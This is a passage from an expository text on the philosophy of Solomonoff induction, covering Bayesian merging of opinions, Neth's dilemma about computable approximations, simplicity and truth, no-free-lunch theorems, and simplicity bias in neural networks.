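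There are also exceptions. Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and an infinite sequence on which their predictions never converge. He contrasts this with a family of rules from Carnap's inductive logic. For a coin, a simple version of these rules gives heads the probability

(heads + λ/2) / (tosses + λ),

where the user chooses λ. Laplace's rule has λ = 2. After three heads in a row, it gives a fourth head a probability of 0.8, while the rule with λ = 20 gives 0.57. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two probabilities are 0.700 and 0.696. Any two of these rules converge on every sequence, without exception, because the fixed number λ becomes negligible beside the number of tosses.

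### When Bayesians with different priors come to agree

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994 that Blackwell and Dubins's condition is also necessary. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Ben gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/4 and gives 3/4 to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads one time in three. If the coin is fair, Ben will come to agree with Ann. If it is biased, he will become nearly certain that the long-run frequency of heads is 1/3, while she remains certain that it is 1/2. Philosophers call it polarization when shared evidence drives two people to maximal disagreement like this.

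The condition refers to all events, including infinitely long ones, so it is hard to judge whether two people satisfy it. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives a condition in terms of individual sequences for Bayesians with computable priors. A sequence is random for a prior if it passes every Martin-Löf test of that prior. If every sequence that is random for Ann's prior is also random for Ben's, then Ann's prior assigns probability 1 to Ben coming to agree with her.

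The proof shows that if Ben's prior violates Blackwell and Dubins's condition, then there is a sequence that is random for Ann but not for Ben.

1. If the condition fails, there is an event to which Ben gives probability zero and Ann gives a probability above some positive number q.
2. For each n, we can therefore find a finite list of opening segments that has a probability below 2^-n for Ben but above q for Ann. An algorithm can find such a list by going through the possibilities, since both priors are computable.
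3. Together these lists form a Martin-Löf test of Ben's prior. A sequence fails the test if its opening segments appear on infinitely many of the lists.
4. By Ann's prior, the probability that a sequence fails is at least q. Her prior also gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that are random for her. At least one sequence is therefore random for Ann but fails Ben's test.

Zaffora Blando obtains the same result for several other definitions of randomness, some stricter and some looser. Two people can also come to agree even if they classify some sequences differently, so the converse does not hold.

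For any computable prior, all universal machines give the same set of Martin-Löf random sequences, so the choice of machine does not affect this theorem. But Ann and Ben still need to share an assumption, which Zaffora Blando interprets as an expectation about large-scale regularities in the data, such as the long-run frequency of heads. Ben can give some weight to possibilities that Ann excludes, but he must take seriously every kind of regularity that she expects.

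### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on the machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer these objections separately, replying to the first that the predictions converge and to the second that we can use computable approximations. Neth argues that they cannot give both replies together.

1. An approximation that we can actually use has to be a computable probability measure.
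2. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may exclude different sequences. One of them can then give a positive probability to an event that the other gives probability zero.
4. Blackwell and Dubins's condition then fails. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the more inclusive prior must give a positive probability to polarization.

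One computable prior might put all its probability on a fair coin, while another puts half on a fair coin and half on "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the first gives another zero a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it more than 0.999. If the zeros never stop, the first prior's probability for the next zero stays at 0.5, and its probability that all later bits are zeros stays at zero. Under the second prior, the probability that all later bits are zeros approaches 1.

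The disagreement can come from the choice of machine or from the method of approximation. So even if everyone accepted binary lambda calculus as the natural language, they would still have to agree on how to approximate the resulting prior.

If we admitted only approximations that satisfy the convergence condition with one another, they would all have to exclude some of the same computable sequences. Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid excluding computable patterns in advance.

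Neth also considers the reply that the universal prior expresses our real opinions and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. He grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior. But he doubts that a person or a physical machine can, because, plausibly, a physical system can represent and act on only a computable one.

Under this argument, two approximations may still converge if they share enough assumptions, as many ordinary Bayesian models do. Their convergence then depends on those assumptions and does not follow from both approximating a universal prior. Neth notes that this is not a new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected to agree without shared assumptions.

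### Why any predictor counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg further objects to approximations of Solomonoff's predictor, arguing that any computable prediction method counts as one for some choice of universal machine and set of limits.

Suppose predictor G always gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever bit has appeared less often so far. On a sequence of zeros, it gives 1 a probability of 0.9 at every step after the first, so it does much worse than guessing. We can still build a universal machine that includes G. If the first input bit is 0, the machine uses the rest of its input to generate data with G's probabilities. If the input begins with 1,000 ones, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. For any other input, it outputs nothing.

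An approximation that includes only hypotheses with code words shorter than 1,000 bits then makes the same predictions as G. After a little over 300 zeros, G would have lost more than 1,000 bits, so the true M for this machine would begin to predict more zeros, but the approximation would never do so. If we raise the limit, the approximation approaches the true M.

If we know only that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction for some machine, we therefore know nothing about how well it predicts. The claim has content only if we specify the machine and the limits beforehand, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did when they trained networks on programs for a particular machine. Someone who calls an existing language model an approximation without naming a machine has not met this condition.

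Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg thinks it offers little practical advice beyond including as many hypotheses as possible. A computable approximation loses the guarantee of success on every computable sequence, which was the reason to admire the ideal, and the theory doesn't show which approximations work better in the short run. He thinks it more useful to ask what assumptions a particular learning method makes and whether they suit the data.

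### Whether simplicity leads to truth

If simple hypotheses were more likely to be true, we would have a reason, independent of anyone's prior opinion, to use short programs. In his 2018 book, Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument for this view, which he finds suggested in many writings on Solomonoff induction.

1. Solomonoff's predictors are the ones that prefer simple continuations of the data.
2. These predictors converge to the truth in essentially every case.
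3. So predictors that prefer simplicity converge to the truth in essentially every case.

Sterkenburg then uses the representation theorem to restate the premises. In his restatement, Solomonoff's predictors are the Bayesian mixtures of all semicomputable semimeasures, and "essentially every case" means every case in which the source is one of the hypotheses. The conclusion becomes that predictors that assume a computable source will succeed if the source is computable.

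He concedes that the conclusion of any valid proof is already contained in its premises, and that a proof can still be useful if it connects two ideas that seemed separate. The argument might therefore regain some force if program length were a natural measure of simplicity, but that brings back the question of which machine to use.

A different defence of short descriptions relies only on counting. Suppose we fix a language before seeing any data and consider the hypotheses it can describe in fewer than 100 bits. There are fewer than 2^100 of them. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 10% of cases has a probability below 0.9^724 of fitting 724 random examples. The chance that any of these wrong hypotheses fits all the examples is therefore less than one in 1,000, so if a short hypothesis does fit, we have good reason to trust it.

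This calculation does not assume that the world is simple. It uses simplicity only to keep the number of candidates small. Any other list of 2^100 hypotheses fixed in advance would give the same guarantee, even if every hypothesis on it were extremely complicated. The guarantee is useless if no hypothesis on the list fits. In learning theory, methods that look for a short hypothesis consistent with the data are called Occam algorithms. Philosophers still dispute what these algorithms can justify, and *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) responds to the philosopher Herrmann on this question.

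### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems are a more general challenge to any universal preference. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version, in which a learner sees the labels of some objects in a finite set and predicts the rest. If every possible labelling is equally probable, all learning methods have the same expected error rate on the remaining objects, which is 50% with two possible labels and 90% with ten. The known labels carry no information about the others, just as three heads don't help predict a fourth toss when all sequences are equally probable.

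Lattimore and Hutter reply that treating all labellings as equally probable is itself a strong and implausible assumption. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. They replace the uniform prior with a normalized version of Solomonoff's and prove that some method has an expected error below 50% under this prior.

They admit that this result is "extremely weak". It applies when the learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of objects, and it relies on one very simple labelling, in which every label is 1. This labelling keeps at least a fixed positive weight however many objects there are, so a learner who has seen only ones can do slightly better than chance by continuing to guess 1.

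Their stronger result concerns a learner who always picks the simplest labelling that fits the known labels. If this learner knows only a small share of the labels, the error rate on the rest is at most about

2 × (complexity of the true labelling) / (number of known labels),

apart from some smaller terms. Suppose there are a million objects that are easy to list, 100,000 of them have known labels, and the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe. The error rate is then at most about 2%, plus up to one percentage point for constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits each.

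The known examples also have to be a varied sample. In one of their illustrations, the objects are the 16 strings of four bits, and each string's label is its first bit. A learner who sees only the eight strings that begin with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0, and will be wrong about the other eight. The theorem avoids this by requiring that the selection of examples have no pattern, and choosing them by coin toss meets this requirement with probability 1.

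Lattimore and Hutter call their preference universal because it favours no class of structured problems over another. But the constants are small only on what they call a natural machine, and a rule's complexity also depends on the machine. If the 1,000-bit rule took 50,000 bits more to describe on another machine, the limit on the error rate would exceed the 50% expected from guessing. Their method is also uncomputable. Sterkenburg maintains that the usual lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems holds for methods we can run, so each must make assumptions that help with some data and hurt with others.

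### A simplicity bias in neural networks

Neural networks are an example of a computable method with such a bias. Sterkenburg discusses a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025), *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*. They set the parameters of a network at random, without training, and recorded which function it computed. Each function took several yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs, for example, there are 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2^128 such functions.

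A uniform prior would give each of these functions a probability of 2^-128. Mingard and colleagues found that random networks produced simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^-K̃, where K̃ is a computable complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The pattern changed little when they drew the parameters from different distributions, and they report similar results with other complexity measures.

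They suggest that this preference may help explain why networks generalize well, since real data often have simple structure. They also point to a similarity with Solomonoff induction, which includes every hypothesis but gives exponentially more weight to simple ones.

Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly important, but objects to treating the networks' prior as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. There are infinitely many universal priors, and every computable predictor favours whatever is short in some code. The finding is informative because it identifies a particular code. He thinks the next step is to work out which kinds of data this preference helps with, and Solomonoff's theory provides no way to do this.
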